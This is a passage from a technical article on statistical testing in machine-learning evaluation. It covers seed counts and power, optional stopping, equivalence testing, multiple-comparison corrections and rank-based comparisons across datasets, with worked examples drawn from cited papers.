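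If the runs are paired, the variance of the paired differences replaces 2σ², as in the formula *Memory or a Clock?* uses for its comparison of agents. In the first section's example, the differences had a mean of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 0.34. The formula gives four pairs for 80 per cent power, but an exact calculation gives six.

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new training method with four baselines in a noisy environment. It found no significant difference with five seeds, but with fifteen seeds p was below 0.002 against every baseline. In a simulation based on the spread of the first five seeds, the power to detect a baseline worst-case result 1.5 times the new method's was only 33 per cent with five seeds, compared with 69 per cent with ten and 84 per cent with fifteen.

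Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the observed difference usually has to be about 0.73 points to be significant in a t-test. If the true difference is 0.3 points, a significant observed difference will typically be more than twice as large.

### Estimating the spread from a pilot

To use the formula, a researcher needs values for σ and Δ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating σ from a pilot of about ten seeds and setting Δ to the smallest improvement worth having. That choice of Δ is safer than using the difference seen in the pilot, which may be far from the true difference.

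In a worked example in *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two ways of adding noise to DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a simulated running robot. In a pilot with five seeds each, the difference was large but not significant. They calculated that if the true difference were as large as the pilot difference, five seeds each would give a 49 per cent chance of detecting it and ten seeds an 81 per cent chance. With ten seeds each, the difference was significant.

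They also show that a small pilot can mislead. The standard deviation of five runs is about 6 per cent below the true value on average, and it often misses by much more. Suppose the true difference is 0.9 standard deviations. A researcher who knows the true spread will choose 17 runs per method. One whose pilot underestimates the spread by 40 per cent, about one standard error below the average estimate, will choose 7. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs per method and a larger experiment than the formula suggests. This is sound advice when runs take little compute, but in this example the pilot alone would exceed the 17 runs per method that the formula requires.

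### False positives with a handful of runs

Colas and colleagues open their paper with learning curves for two algorithms that are actually the same program, trained with five seeds each on the same simulated robot. The first still looks clearly better. Welch's t-test gives p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference runs from 259 to 1,564 units of reward.

A single false positive is little evidence that a test is invalid, since a valid test produces one in about every twenty comparisons of an algorithm with itself. To measure the rate, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drew two random groups from them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a difference about 10 per cent of the time, and Welch's t-test slightly more than 5 per cent. The bootstrap does worse because a few values represent the full distribution poorly, whereas Welch's test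 compensates with a higher cut-off. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test and advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

With a suitable test, small samples therefore need not raise the Type I error rate much. But they reduce power, which increases the share of significant results that are false, as in the example of the 100 ideas.

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for improvements of one or two points. The researcher trains both methods with the same seeds and takes the difference in score for each seed. The improvement counts as significant only if a bootstrap interval lies entirely above zero and a sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05. If the methods are equally good, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the sign-flip test considers every possible pattern of signs. The p-value is the share of these patterns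 that give an average at least as far from zero as the one observed.

Du tested the rule with three seeds on image and text classification, and no comparison passed. None could have, because three differences have only eight possible sign patterns, and even when all three favour the new method, the mirror-image pattern is just as extreme. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/8, or 0.25, however large the improvement. One comparison on news articles failed even though the new version gained 1.03 points on average, with a bootstrap interval of 0.76 to 1.20 and p = 0.003 from Welch's test. Du expects the rule to detect moderate improvements with five or more seeds, but the sign-flip test, like Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, needs at least six pairs.

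Du's check for false positives is also uninformative because it compared two training runs of the same model with the same seed, so every difference was exactly zero. Estimating how often a test finds a difference between equal methods requires different seeds, which Colas and colleagues used. Du is right that three seeds are weak evidence for a small gain, but the experiments don't show that the protocol separates real gains from false ones.

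### Whether a significant result would replicate

Many researchers take a significant result to mean that a repeat of the experiment would probably be significant too. Berrar calculated the probability that a repeat with the same methods and sample sizes, but new data from the same population, would give a significant result in the same direction.

The probability of replicating a significant result is the power of the experiment, which depends on the unknown true difference. Berrar uses the observed difference as an estimate of the true one. If p was exactly 0.05, the observed result was at the cut-off, so the next result is about equally likely to fall on either side of it, and the probability of replication is only about 50 per cent. For p = 0.01 it is about 75 per cent, and for a 95 per cent chance of replication p has to be about 0.003.

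Berrar checked these figures on artificial data. In one simulation, he used 10-fold cross-validation to compare two identical classifiers but gave one of them the right answers to a few test items. When he revealed 3 per cent of the answers, the average result corresponded to p = 0.034, and 496 of 1,000 repeats were significant. When he revealed 7 per cent, the average result corresponded to p = 0.004, and about 97 per cent of repeats were significant.

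The finding about p-values near 0.05 is well supported, but the threshold of 0.003 applies only to the kinds of test Berrar studied. A t-test on ten folds has nine degrees of freedom, so p = 0.003 requires a t statistic of about 4, far above the cut-off of 2.26 for p = 0.05. When the sample is large enough for a normal approximation, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 0.0003.

Estimates of the replication probability from a single experiment are also very uncertain. For p = 0.05 in 10-fold cross-validation, Berrar's 95 per cent interval runs from 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. His simulations used the average result of many repeats, whereas published results have usually been selected because they were significant, so their observed differences tend to be too large. The true replication probability will therefore often be lower than the formula's estimate.

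The 70 per cent power calculated for the first section's example is the chance that five new pairs of runs, with new seeds on the same data, would again give a significant result if the true difference on that data is 0.5 points. The chance could be quite different with new training and test data.

A lower threshold requires more runs. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting a difference of 0.5 points with 80 per cent power takes 16 runs per method at a threshold of 0.05 and 29 at 0.003.

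### Adding seeds until p drops below 0.05

A researcher who gets p = 0.08 with five seeds may run five more and test again, which statisticians call optional stopping. If the researcher stops as soon as p is below 0.05 and otherwise adds more runs, each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. The table shows how this chance grows when the methods are equally good, the tests are equally spaced and the spread between runs is known.

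| Number of tests | Chance that at least one is significant (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 19 |
| 20 | 25 |

Testing again after each new run, and stopping once the result is significant, raises the false-positive rate. The increase is smaller than it would be for unrelated tests, because each test reuses the earlier runs, but with no limit on the number of runs a significant result is eventually certain. Even the option of adding one observation raises the rate, and the title of *One optional observation inflates α by 100/√n per cent* (2007) gives the approximate size of the increase. With 25 observations, the rate rises by about a fifth, from 5 per cent to 6.

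The effect can be much larger for other procedures. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) studied tests that use a trained classifier to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. One such test, repeated after each new batch of data, had a Type I error rate above 60 per cent after 20 batches, compared with 64 per cent for 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level.

Benavoli and colleagues criticize p-values for depending on the researcher's intentions, since the correct p-value for the same ten runs is different if the researcher would have stopped at five. But the stopping rule matters because, as the table shows, it changes how often researchers who follow it report differences that do not exist.

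*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disagrees with the usual description. It argues that an error rate belongs to the inference a researcher reports, so a claim based on the final test alone has that test's error rate, and the higher rate applies only to a claim about the whole series. The dispute is about which rate to call the Type I error rate. It does not reduce the number of papers that report a difference between equal methods, which is what their readers care about.

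The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance. The plan for *Memory or a Clock?*, written before training began, specified three pilot seeds and a rule for generating 27 more, which ruled out both stopping early and choosing favourable seeds. Researchers can also plan several tests and use a stricter threshold for each. With two equally spaced tests, a threshold of 0.029 at each keeps the overall error rate at 5 per cent. The second experiment in *Procedural Adversarial Learning* had p below 0.002 at fifteen seeds, so it would easily pass this threshold even if the researchers added seeds because the first result was disappointing.

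A researcher who cannot plan when to stop can use e-values instead. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of reform in statistics, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose that, under the null hypothesis, B is equally likely to win or lose against A on each seed. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets 80% of the current total on B each time, so the total is multiplied by 1.8 when B wins and by 0.2 when A wins. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore check the total after every run and stop as soon as it reaches 20, which takes at least six wins with these bets.

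*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulated this kind of continuous monitoring with up to 500 coin tosses. The false-positive rate was 4.2 per cent over 10,000 repeats. It rose to 22.5 per cent when the odds were fitted to the same tosses being bet on, so the gambler must choose the odds before seeing each result. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) concludes that planned interim tests have more power than continuous monitoring when the researcher can keep to a fixed schedule.

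### Showing that two methods are equivalent

Researchers sometimes want to show that a simpler method, or one that needs less compute, is as good as an established one. A non-significant difference can't show this.

Equivalence testing starts from the opposite null hypothesis. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin of practical equivalence, δ, which is the largest difference that would not matter. (Bayesian comparisons use the same idea under the name "region of practical equivalence".) The null hypothesis is that the methods differ by at least δ, and the researcher tries to reject it with two one-sided tests, a procedure known as TOST:

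t₁ = (d̄ + δ) / SE

t₂ = (d̄ − δ) / SE

Here d̄ is the observed difference, B minus A, and SE is its standard error. The researcher can reject the hypothesis that B is worse by δ or more if t₁ is large enough, and the hypothesis that B is better by δ or more if t₂ is far enough below zero. Both tests must be significant at the 5 per cent level, which happens exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

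In the first section's example, the 90 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8 points. If the researcher had chosen a margin of one point in advance, B would be significantly better than A, but the two would be equivalent for practical purposes. Knopov and Shvai found the same combination in real data when they compared two learning rates for fine-tuning the MultiBERTs models on MNLI, using 25 matched pairs of runs. The difference was 0.40 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.28 to 0.52, which lies entirely above zero and below a margin of one point.

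#### Two runs where twelve were needed

Knopov and Shvai developed their method after an equivalence test failed in their image-model experiment, which had two runs of each training method. The average AUROC scores, 0.702 and 0.708, differed by less than the chosen margin of 0.01, but the test gave p = 0.33.

The experiment had almost no chance of success. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.008, so with two runs per method the 90 per cent interval would extend about 0.023 to either side of the observed difference. Even if the two averages had been identical, the interval would have been too wide to fit within a margin of 0.01. The test could succeed only if the runs happened to be unusually close together, which occurred about 3 per cent of the time in a simulation of two equally good methods with the same spread.

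For 80 per cent power when the methods are exactly equal, the number of runs per method is approximately

n = 2σ² (1.64 + 1.28)² / δ².

This gives 11 runs, or 12 after a correction for small samples. A margin of 0.005 would require 45 runs per method. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056 instead of zero, 12 runs would give only 36 per cent power with the original margin, and reaching 80 per cent power would require about 42 runs.

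The figure of 12 is very uncertain, because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from two runs of each method. When Knopov and Shvai put the ends of a 95 per cent interval for the variance into the formula, the required number ranged from 4 to more than 3,500. A narrower interval, which assumes that both methods have the same variance, still gave a range of 4 to about 430.

They recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, then using the formula to set the size of the main experiment. To test this plan, they drew pilots of five runs per method from the collection of 1,000 small image classifiers and then drew new runs for the main experiment. Both sets of runs came from the same method, so the two were equivalent. With a margin of one point, the test established equivalence in only 60 per cent of cases instead of the intended 80. About two thirds of the pilots led to a main experiment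 that was too small, partly because most of them contained none of the rare runs with very low scores.

Using an upper confidence limit for the pilot variance raised the success rate to 78 per cent. It also raised the average number of runs, including the pilot, from 77 to 121. A researcher who knew the true variance would have needed 66 runs.

Rare failures can also make it too easy to conclude that two methods are equivalent. If one method fails badly in one run in twenty and the other never fails, five runs of each will usually contain no failure, and the methods will look alike. Knopov and Shvai advise researchers to inspect the individual runs and report the failure rate separately, but a short series without failures cannot rule out rare ones.

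The choice of margin matters as much as the number of runs. On RTE, where fine-tuning is unstable, a margin of one point would take 636 runs per method by one calculation, while a margin of five points would take 27. A researcher could do fewer runs by choosing the wider margin, but a difference of five points would matter to most people who use the model. The margin has to depend on how large a difference matters in practice, which will make some experiments too expensive.

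### Getting more precision from each run

Since runs take a lot of computation, researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. Pairing scores by seed can help, but how much is hard to predict. In the comparisons that Knopov and Shvai analysed, the correlation between the scores of two methods with the same seed ranged from −0.51 to +0.80. When the correlation is negative, pairing increases the variance of the difference between the scores.

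In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) used the records that training software already keeps. If a run's early validation loss partly predicts its final accuracy, the researcher can subtract the predictable part to reduce the unexplained variation between runs. A log statistic with correlation ρ to final accuracy can remove at most a share ρ² of the variance. Huang adjusted each model separately, because their early losses may differ for reasons that are part of the difference under study. The adjustment changes the confidence interval around the estimated difference but not the estimate itself.

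Huang trained three image models 50 times on each of three datasets. The adjustment used validation loss a third of the way through training, a statistic chosen in advance. With 50 runs per model, it narrowed the intervals in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 8.8 per cent, about as much as ten extra runs of each model would. With ten runs per model, it widened the intervals in all nine comparisons, by up to 12.4 per cent, because ten runs are too few to estimate the adjustment well.

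Searching the logs for a better statistic often made the problem worse. Each combination of model and dataset had between 672 and 1,719 candidate statistics, and the one with the highest correlation in some of the runs often had a much lower correlation in the others.

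## Standard corrections for many comparisons, and what they assume

Most of the examples so far have compared two methods, but papers usually compare more, and the number of tests grows quickly. Ten methods make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Testing every pair on ten datasets with three metrics takes 1,350 tests. Even if all ten methods are equally good, about 68 tests will be significant at the 5 per cent level on average.

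The chance of at least one false finding in m independent tests is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 26 per cent for six tests and 90 per cent for 45. But comparisons between pairs of methods are not independent, because each method appears in several of them. If ten equally good methods have scores with independent, normally distributed noise of equal size, the chance that at least one of the 45 pairs is significant is about 63 per cent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six uncorrected tests produced at least one false finding in 19 per cent of 2,000 repeats, which is below 26 per cent but almost four times the intended rate.

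### Four corrections applied to the same results

Suppose a researcher trains four methods, W, X, Y and Z, eight times each on the same data with unrelated seeds. Their average accuracies are 90.80, 90.93, 91.36 and 91.43 per cent, and each method has a standard deviation of 0.4 points between runs. The standard error of the difference between any two averages is 0.4 × √(2/8) = 0.2 points. The table gives the p-values from t-tests with 28 degrees of freedom and the threshold each must meet under three corrections.

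| Pair | Difference (points) | p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W and Z | 0.63 | 0.0039 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| W and Y | 0.56 | 0.0092 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| X and Z | 0.50 | 0.019 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| X and Y | 0.43 | 0.040 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| W and X | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Y and Z | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

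Without a correction, four of the six differences are significant.

Bonferroni's correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With six tests, the threshold is 0.0083, and only the difference between W and Z remains significant. The chance of at least one false finding, called the family-wise error rate, cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the separate tests, which is 6 × 0.0083 = 0.05. This limit holds however the tests are related, so the correction does not assume independence, although Demšar attributes its weakness to such an assumption.

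Holm's procedure takes the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Here it also finds the difference between W and Y significant. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's. If k of the six null hypotheses are true, it can reject at most 6 − k others before it reaches the first true one, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of k true null hypotheses gives a p-value that small is at most 5 per cent. Holm's procedure never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's, whose only advantage is simplicity.

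The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/6, and counts the k differences with the smallest p-values as significant. In the example, three differences are significant. Over many such experiments, the average share of false findings among the differences counted as significant is at most 5 per cent, provided the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. Demšar thinks this procedure is less suitable for machine learning because the researcher has to decide what false discovery rate is acceptable. That objection is weak, since someone has to choose the family-wise rate too. A stronger objection is that a paper often depends on one main comparison, and being right about the others does not make up for an error in that one.

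Tukey's honestly significant difference uses the averages themselves. Two methods differ significantly if their averages are at least

q × s / √n

apart, where s is the standard deviation between runs and n the number of runs per method. The value of q comes from the studentised range distribution, which describes the gap between the highest and lowest of several averages when all the methods are equally good. If even the largest gap exceeds the cut-off in only 5 per cent of experiments, the family-wise error rate is 5 per cent. For four methods and 28 degrees of freedom q is 3.86, so the cut-off is 0.55 points, and the differences between W and Z and between W and Y exceed it. Bonferroni's correction requires 0.57 points because it ignores the fact that all six differences come from only four averages. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns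 against such needlessly strict corrections when the comparisons share test items and are strongly dependent.

Tukey's guarantee is exact only when every method has the same number of observations and the errors are independent and normal with equal variance. Mandujano Reyes notes that it is only approximate for mixed-effects models and unbalanced designs, where Holm's or Bonferroni's correction still gives a guarantee.

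The right family of tests depends on the claim. If the researcher had decided in advance to ask only whether X, Y and Z differ from an established method W, there would be three tests and Bonferroni's threshold would be 0.0167. A ranking implies many more tests. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, ranks nine models by their published accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. It applies Holm's correction to all 36 pairs, not just the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. After this correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours are not significant, including one of 1.3 points.

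Borderline results may also depend on which valid analysis a researcher chooses. Mandujano Reyes compared six models of about seven billion parameters each on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same test. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without a correction, and three did with Holm's or Bonferroni's correction. One of those three was no longer significant when he used a mixed-effects model, which gave p = 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

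### Uncorrected tests in information retrieval

A correction removes real differences along with false ones, and the two are easy to confuse. Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, studied experiments on search systems. In their field, a "run" is one system's output on a set of search topics, so their results concern variation between topics and involve no retraining.

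They used results from three years of TREC, an evaluation campaign in which research groups submit the output of their systems. They randomly drew two separate sets of topics of equal size and tested every pair of systems on each set, using t-tests without correction, t-tests with Bonferroni's correction, and Tukey's test. They repeated this 1,000 times. They compared all the systems in a year with each other, and then only systems from the same research group, which is closer to what a typical paper does. The table gives their results for the largest topic sets. The last column is 5 per cent of the pairs, the number of false findings to expect if no two systems really differed.

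| Year and comparison | Pairs | Significant without correction | Still significant, Tukey (%) | Still significant, Bonferroni (%) | 5% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, all systems | 5,995 | 4,721 | 66 | 67 | 300 |
| 2004, same group | 435 | 264 | 63 | 67 | 22 |
| 2017, all systems | 2,775 | 1,927 | 58 | 41 | 139 |
| 2017, same group | 254 | 123 | 47 | 39 | 13 |
| 2018, all systems | 2,556 | 1,680 | 59 | 48 | 128 |
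| 2018, same group | 249 | 87 | 63 | 48 | 12 |

Ferro and Sanderson conclude that 40 to 50 per cent of uncorrected significant results are probably Type I errors. They did not know which systems were really equal, and inferred the errors from the results that lost significance after correction. The last column shows that their estimate is too high if each t-test has its nominal error rate. Among all the systems of 2004, for example, we should expect at most about 300 false findings, or 6 per cent of the 4,721 significant results. The highest share in the table is 14 per cent. Most of the results that lost significance were therefore probably real differences that did not meet the stricter threshold.

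The t-test seems to have its nominal error rate on data of this kind. In *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) fitted statistical models to TREC results and used them to simulate new topics for pairs of systems whose true averages they knew. They computed more than 500 million p-values from several tests, and the t-test's error rate stayed at the chosen level with 25, 50 and 100 topics. They also warn against counting a disagreement between two halves of a topic set as a Type I error, because the test may have missed a real difference in one half.

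This affects another of Ferro and Sanderson's findings, that significant differences between systems from the same group often failed to recur on the other topic set. With Tukey's test and about 125 topics in each set, 22 per cent of one group's significant differences in 2004 failed to recur, compared with 9 per cent for all systems. Systems from the same group tend to be similar, so low power would produce the same pattern.

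Their advice to correct for multiple tests still holds for anyone who wants to claim that every difference in a table is real. If many of the systems are equally good, thousands of uncorrected pairwise comparisons will almost certainly produce at least one false finding. The probability of at least one false finding is the family-wise error rate, and it can be high even when only a small share of the findings are false.

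### Ranking methods across several datasets

When a paper compares several methods on several datasets, researchers often follow a procedure that Demšar made customary. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, still describe it as the long-standing gold standard. It works like this:

1. On each dataset, rank the methods from best (1) to worst (k). Tied methods share the average of their ranks.
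2. Average each method's ranks over the N datasets to get R₁ to R_k.
3. Use the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ more than they would if all the methods were equally good.
4. If they do, use the Nemenyi test to find out which pairs of methods differ.

The Friedman statistic is

χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] × [ΣR_j² − k(k + 1)²/4],

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Demšar prefers a less conservative version, F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²), with k − 1 and (k − 1)(N − 1) degrees of freedom. In the Nemenyi test, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

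CD = q √(k(k + 1) / (6N)).

This is Tukey's idea applied to ranks, and q is the studentised range value divided by √2.

Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a method for training decision trees, on 14 datasets. One version uses default settings, one tunes the setting m, one tunes the setting cf, and one tunes both.

| Version | Average rank | p against default | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
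| Both tuned | 1.964 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| m tuned | 2.000 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| cf tuned | 2.893 | 0.607 | 0.050 |
| Default | 3.143 | | |

On the same 14 datasets, the choice of test changes which differences are significant. The Friedman test gives χ² = 9.28 and F = 3.69. This F value is above the 5 per cent cut-off of 2.85, so the versions do not all perform equally well. But the Nemenyi test cannot identify which versions differ, because its critical difference is 1.25 and the largest gap between ranks is only 1.18. A researcher who had planned only to compare the three tuned versions with the default would find one significant improvement with Bonferroni's correction and two with Holm's from the same data.

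Demšar chose ranks because scores on different datasets are hard to compare. A gain of one point may be large on one dataset and trivial on another, and an average of raw scores can depend mostly on one unusual dataset. Ranks avoid both problems and do not require normally distributed scores.

### Two runs and two hundred enter alike

The procedure takes one number for each method on each dataset, usually an average over runs or cross-validation folds. Demšar deliberately leaves out the variance of these averages and requires only that they be reliable. A method that leads by 0.01 points after two runs gets the same rank as one that leads by five points after 200 runs.

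This is reasonable when the claim is about new datasets. Suppose that the true difference between two methods varies from one dataset to another with variance τ², and that the difference between single runs on one dataset has variance σ². With R runs on each of N datasets, the average difference has variance

(τ² + σ²/R) / N.

The observed differences vary across datasets for both reasons, so their spread includes the noise from training, and a test that uses this spread does not require σ². If τ and σ are both one point and there are 20 datasets, the standard error is 0.27 points with two runs per dataset and 0.22 with 200. Doubling the number of datasets would reduce it more than the 198 extra runs per dataset do. The same reasoning applies to ranks, although there is no such simple formula. Too few runs therefore reduce power without raising the Type I error rate.

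That defence assumes that training noise is independent across datasets. It fails if the researcher pretrains one language model with each method and scores each model on 20 benchmarks, because a lucky pretraining run may raise all 20 scores together, and this luck cannot be detected from the spread across benchmarks. The defence also does not apply to a claim about a single dataset, since one row of ranks contains no measure of uncertainty.

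Demšar considered using the individual results within each dataset. Versions of the Friedman test and analysis of variance can use them, but require independent observations. Runs with different seeds on fixed data meet this requirement, but the cross-validation results he had in mind do not.

Treating datasets as a random sample is questionable. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, point out that researchers often develop and select methods on the same benchmark they later report, so it is unclear what population the results represent. They suggest reading the p-value as a description of how strongly two methods differ on the benchmark rather than as a prediction about other data.

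### When the verdict depends on the other methods

Another weakness of the Nemenyi test is that a method's rank depends on every method in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that changing the other methods can change the verdict on two methods whose own results stay the same. In their example, A scores 50 per cent on ten datasets and 80 on another ten, and B does the reverse. Each wins ten times by 30 points, so any sensible test of the two alone gives p = 1. Benavoli et al. then add three more methods to the comparison.

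| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on datasets 1 to 10 (%) | 50 | 80 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Accuracy on datasets 11 to 20 (%) | 80 | 50 | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Rank on datasets 1 to 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank on datasets 11 to 20 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Average rank | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

When B beats A, the three other methods rank between them, so B finishes four ranks ahead. When A beats B, no other method ranks between them, so A finishes one rank ahead. The average ranks now differ by 1.5, which is more than the critical difference of 1.4, so B is significantly better than A by this test.

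The pool can also hide a real difference between two methods. In a simulation with 20 datasets, a test of A and B alone detected B's advantage 94 per cent of the time. When the pool included three much better methods, the mean-ranks test detected it less than 5 per cent of the time. The extra methods did not change the gap in ranks between A and B, but they raised the critical difference by a factor of √5.

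The same thing happened with real classifiers when Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a more elaborate version, hidden naive Bayes, on 54 datasets. Each test also included two of five other classifiers. The difference was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs and not with the other three. A researcher could benefit from this, perhaps without meaning to, by including several weaker variants of a new method. The variants widen the gap in rank between the new method and a rival when the new method wins, but not when it loses.

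They propose instead comparing each pair with Wilcoxon's signed-rank test or the sign test, which use only the two methods' own scores, and then correcting for the number of pairs. For the two versions of naive Bayes, Wilcoxon's test gives p = 0.0002 whatever the other classifiers are. The difference remains significant even after Bonferroni's correction for all 21 pairs of the seven classifiers.

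Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues reply that the result still depends on the pool of methods compared, because the correction depends on it. They took four methods for classifying time series, with results on 108 datasets, and added every possible set of four others from a collection of 23. The Wilcoxon p-values for the original four never changed, but after Holm's correction the 3,876 pools produced four different patterns of significant differences among those four. Someone who wants to claim that a new method is not significantly worse than the best existing one can add methods to the comparison until the threshold is strict enough.

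They would therefore drop the correction and control the risk of error for each pair separately. They propose a table that gives the mean difference, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected p-value for each pair of methods. In their own data, MultiROCKET beats H-InceptionTime on 60 datasets and loses on 36, with p = 0.015. This difference is significant in their table but not after Holm's correction for the ten pairs among five methods.

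This dependence is more serious with mean ranks than with Holm's correction. Irrelevant methods change the measured difference between A and B when researchers use mean ranks, but under Holm's correction they change only how much evidence the researcher demands. That change is unavoidable if the error rate is to cover a whole family of tests. A reader who cares about one pair named in advance can reasonably use the uncorrected p-value, while one who picks the most impressive result out of 45 needs the correction. Researchers can serve both readers by publishing the uncorrected p-values along with the number of comparisons.

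Average ranks also don't reflect the size of each win. Rajabinasab and colleagues give an example in which one method beats another by 45 points on 20 datasets and loses by one point on 20 others, and both get the same average rank. They propose weighting each rank by how far a score lies above the worst score on that dataset. But the weights depend on the best and worst methods in the pool, so the weighting makes the problem of irrelevant methods worse. Wilcoxon's test already handles much of their example because it ranks the differences by size. On those 40 datasets, it would favour the first method with p below 0.01.

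### Counting the datasets on which a gain holds

An average rank does not show on how many datasets a method is better. Researchers in natural language processing often test each dataset separately and report that a new method is significantly better on, say, ten out of twelve. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) shows that such counts tend to be too high. The paper describes repeated simulations of 100 datasets on which two methods were equally good. In more than 94 per cent of the repeats, at least one dataset had a p-value below 0.05, so the count exceeded its true value of zero.

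Their method gives a number of datasets that is unlikely to be an overestimate. Let p₍ᵤ₎ be the u-th smallest of N p-values. To claim that A is better on at least u datasets, the researcher computes

(N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

and checks that it is at most 0.05, and that the same holds for every smaller u. The reported count is the largest u that passes. To see why this works, suppose that A is really better on only u − 1 datasets. Then at least one of the u smallest p-values must come from the N − u + 1 datasets on which A has no advantage. The chance that any of those datasets gives a p-value of 0.05/(N − u + 1) or less is at most 5 per cent, by the same reasoning as Bonferroni's.

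Dror and colleagues apply this to two methods for classifying product reviews as positive or negative. Each method trains on one of four product types and is tested on another, which makes 12 combinations. Ten of the p-values are below 0.05. The sixth smallest is 0.0038, and 7 × 0.0038 = 0.027 is below 0.05, but the seventh is 0.0119, and 6 × 0.0119 = 0.071 is above it. The data therefore support a gain on at least six combinations. Holm's procedure, which Dror and colleagues recommend for identifying which datasets show a gain, also identifies six. If there are many datasets and a few mistakes are tolerable, they suggest the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead.

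When the datasets are independent, a version based on Fisher's method for combining p-values can find more. It replaces the formula above with the probability that a chi-squared variable with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom is at least

−2 × (ln p₍ᵤ₎ + … + ln p₍N₎).

In a comparison of Mate and Redshift, two programs that analyse sentence structure, the p-values were below 0.05 on only two of seven types of text, but between 0.08 and 0.10 on four others. Bonferroni's version supports a gain on one type of text, and Fisher's on five. Demšar had made a similar point with an imaginary case in which one method beats another on all 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Counting only the significant wins would ignore overwhelming evidence that the first method is better.

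Fisher's version is unsafe when the datasets are related. In a second simulation by Dror and colleagues, with correlated results and no real differences, it overestimated the count 23 per cent of the time, compared with under 5 per cent for Bonferroni's version. Several of the review combinations share a test set, so six is the safer count. That count applies only to the models already trained, because the p-values came from McNemar's test, and no correction can turn them into evidence about retraining.

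## Corrections that take run-to-run variance into account

The corrections of Bonferroni, Holm, and Benjamini and Hochberg take a list of p-values and determine which are small enough to count as significant. They don't use the scores themselves, but they can still account for run-to-run variance if each p-value is computed from independent runs and so already reflects it. However, a few runs rarely give very small p-values, and a correction that handles all the comparisons together might make better use of the data.

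### Correcting p-values that are wrong to begin with

A correction works only if each p-value is valid, meaning that when there is no difference, p falls below any threshold t, even a very small one, with a probability of at most t. With ten methods and 45 pairs, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/45, or 0.0011, so a difference has to reach 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96.

If a test's standard error is too small by a factor of k, its real Type I error rate is P(|Z| > c/k) under a normal approximation, where c is the cut-off of 1.96 or 3.26. The table applies this formula to tests from earlier sections.

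| Test | k | Type I error at 0.05 (%) | Type I error at 0.05/45 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid test | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Item bootstrap on single runs of an unstable method | 2 | 33 | 10 |
| Ordinary t-test, 10 repeats of 10-fold cross-validation | 3.5 | 57 | 35 |
| Ordinary t-test, 100 repeats | 10.6 | 85 | 76 |

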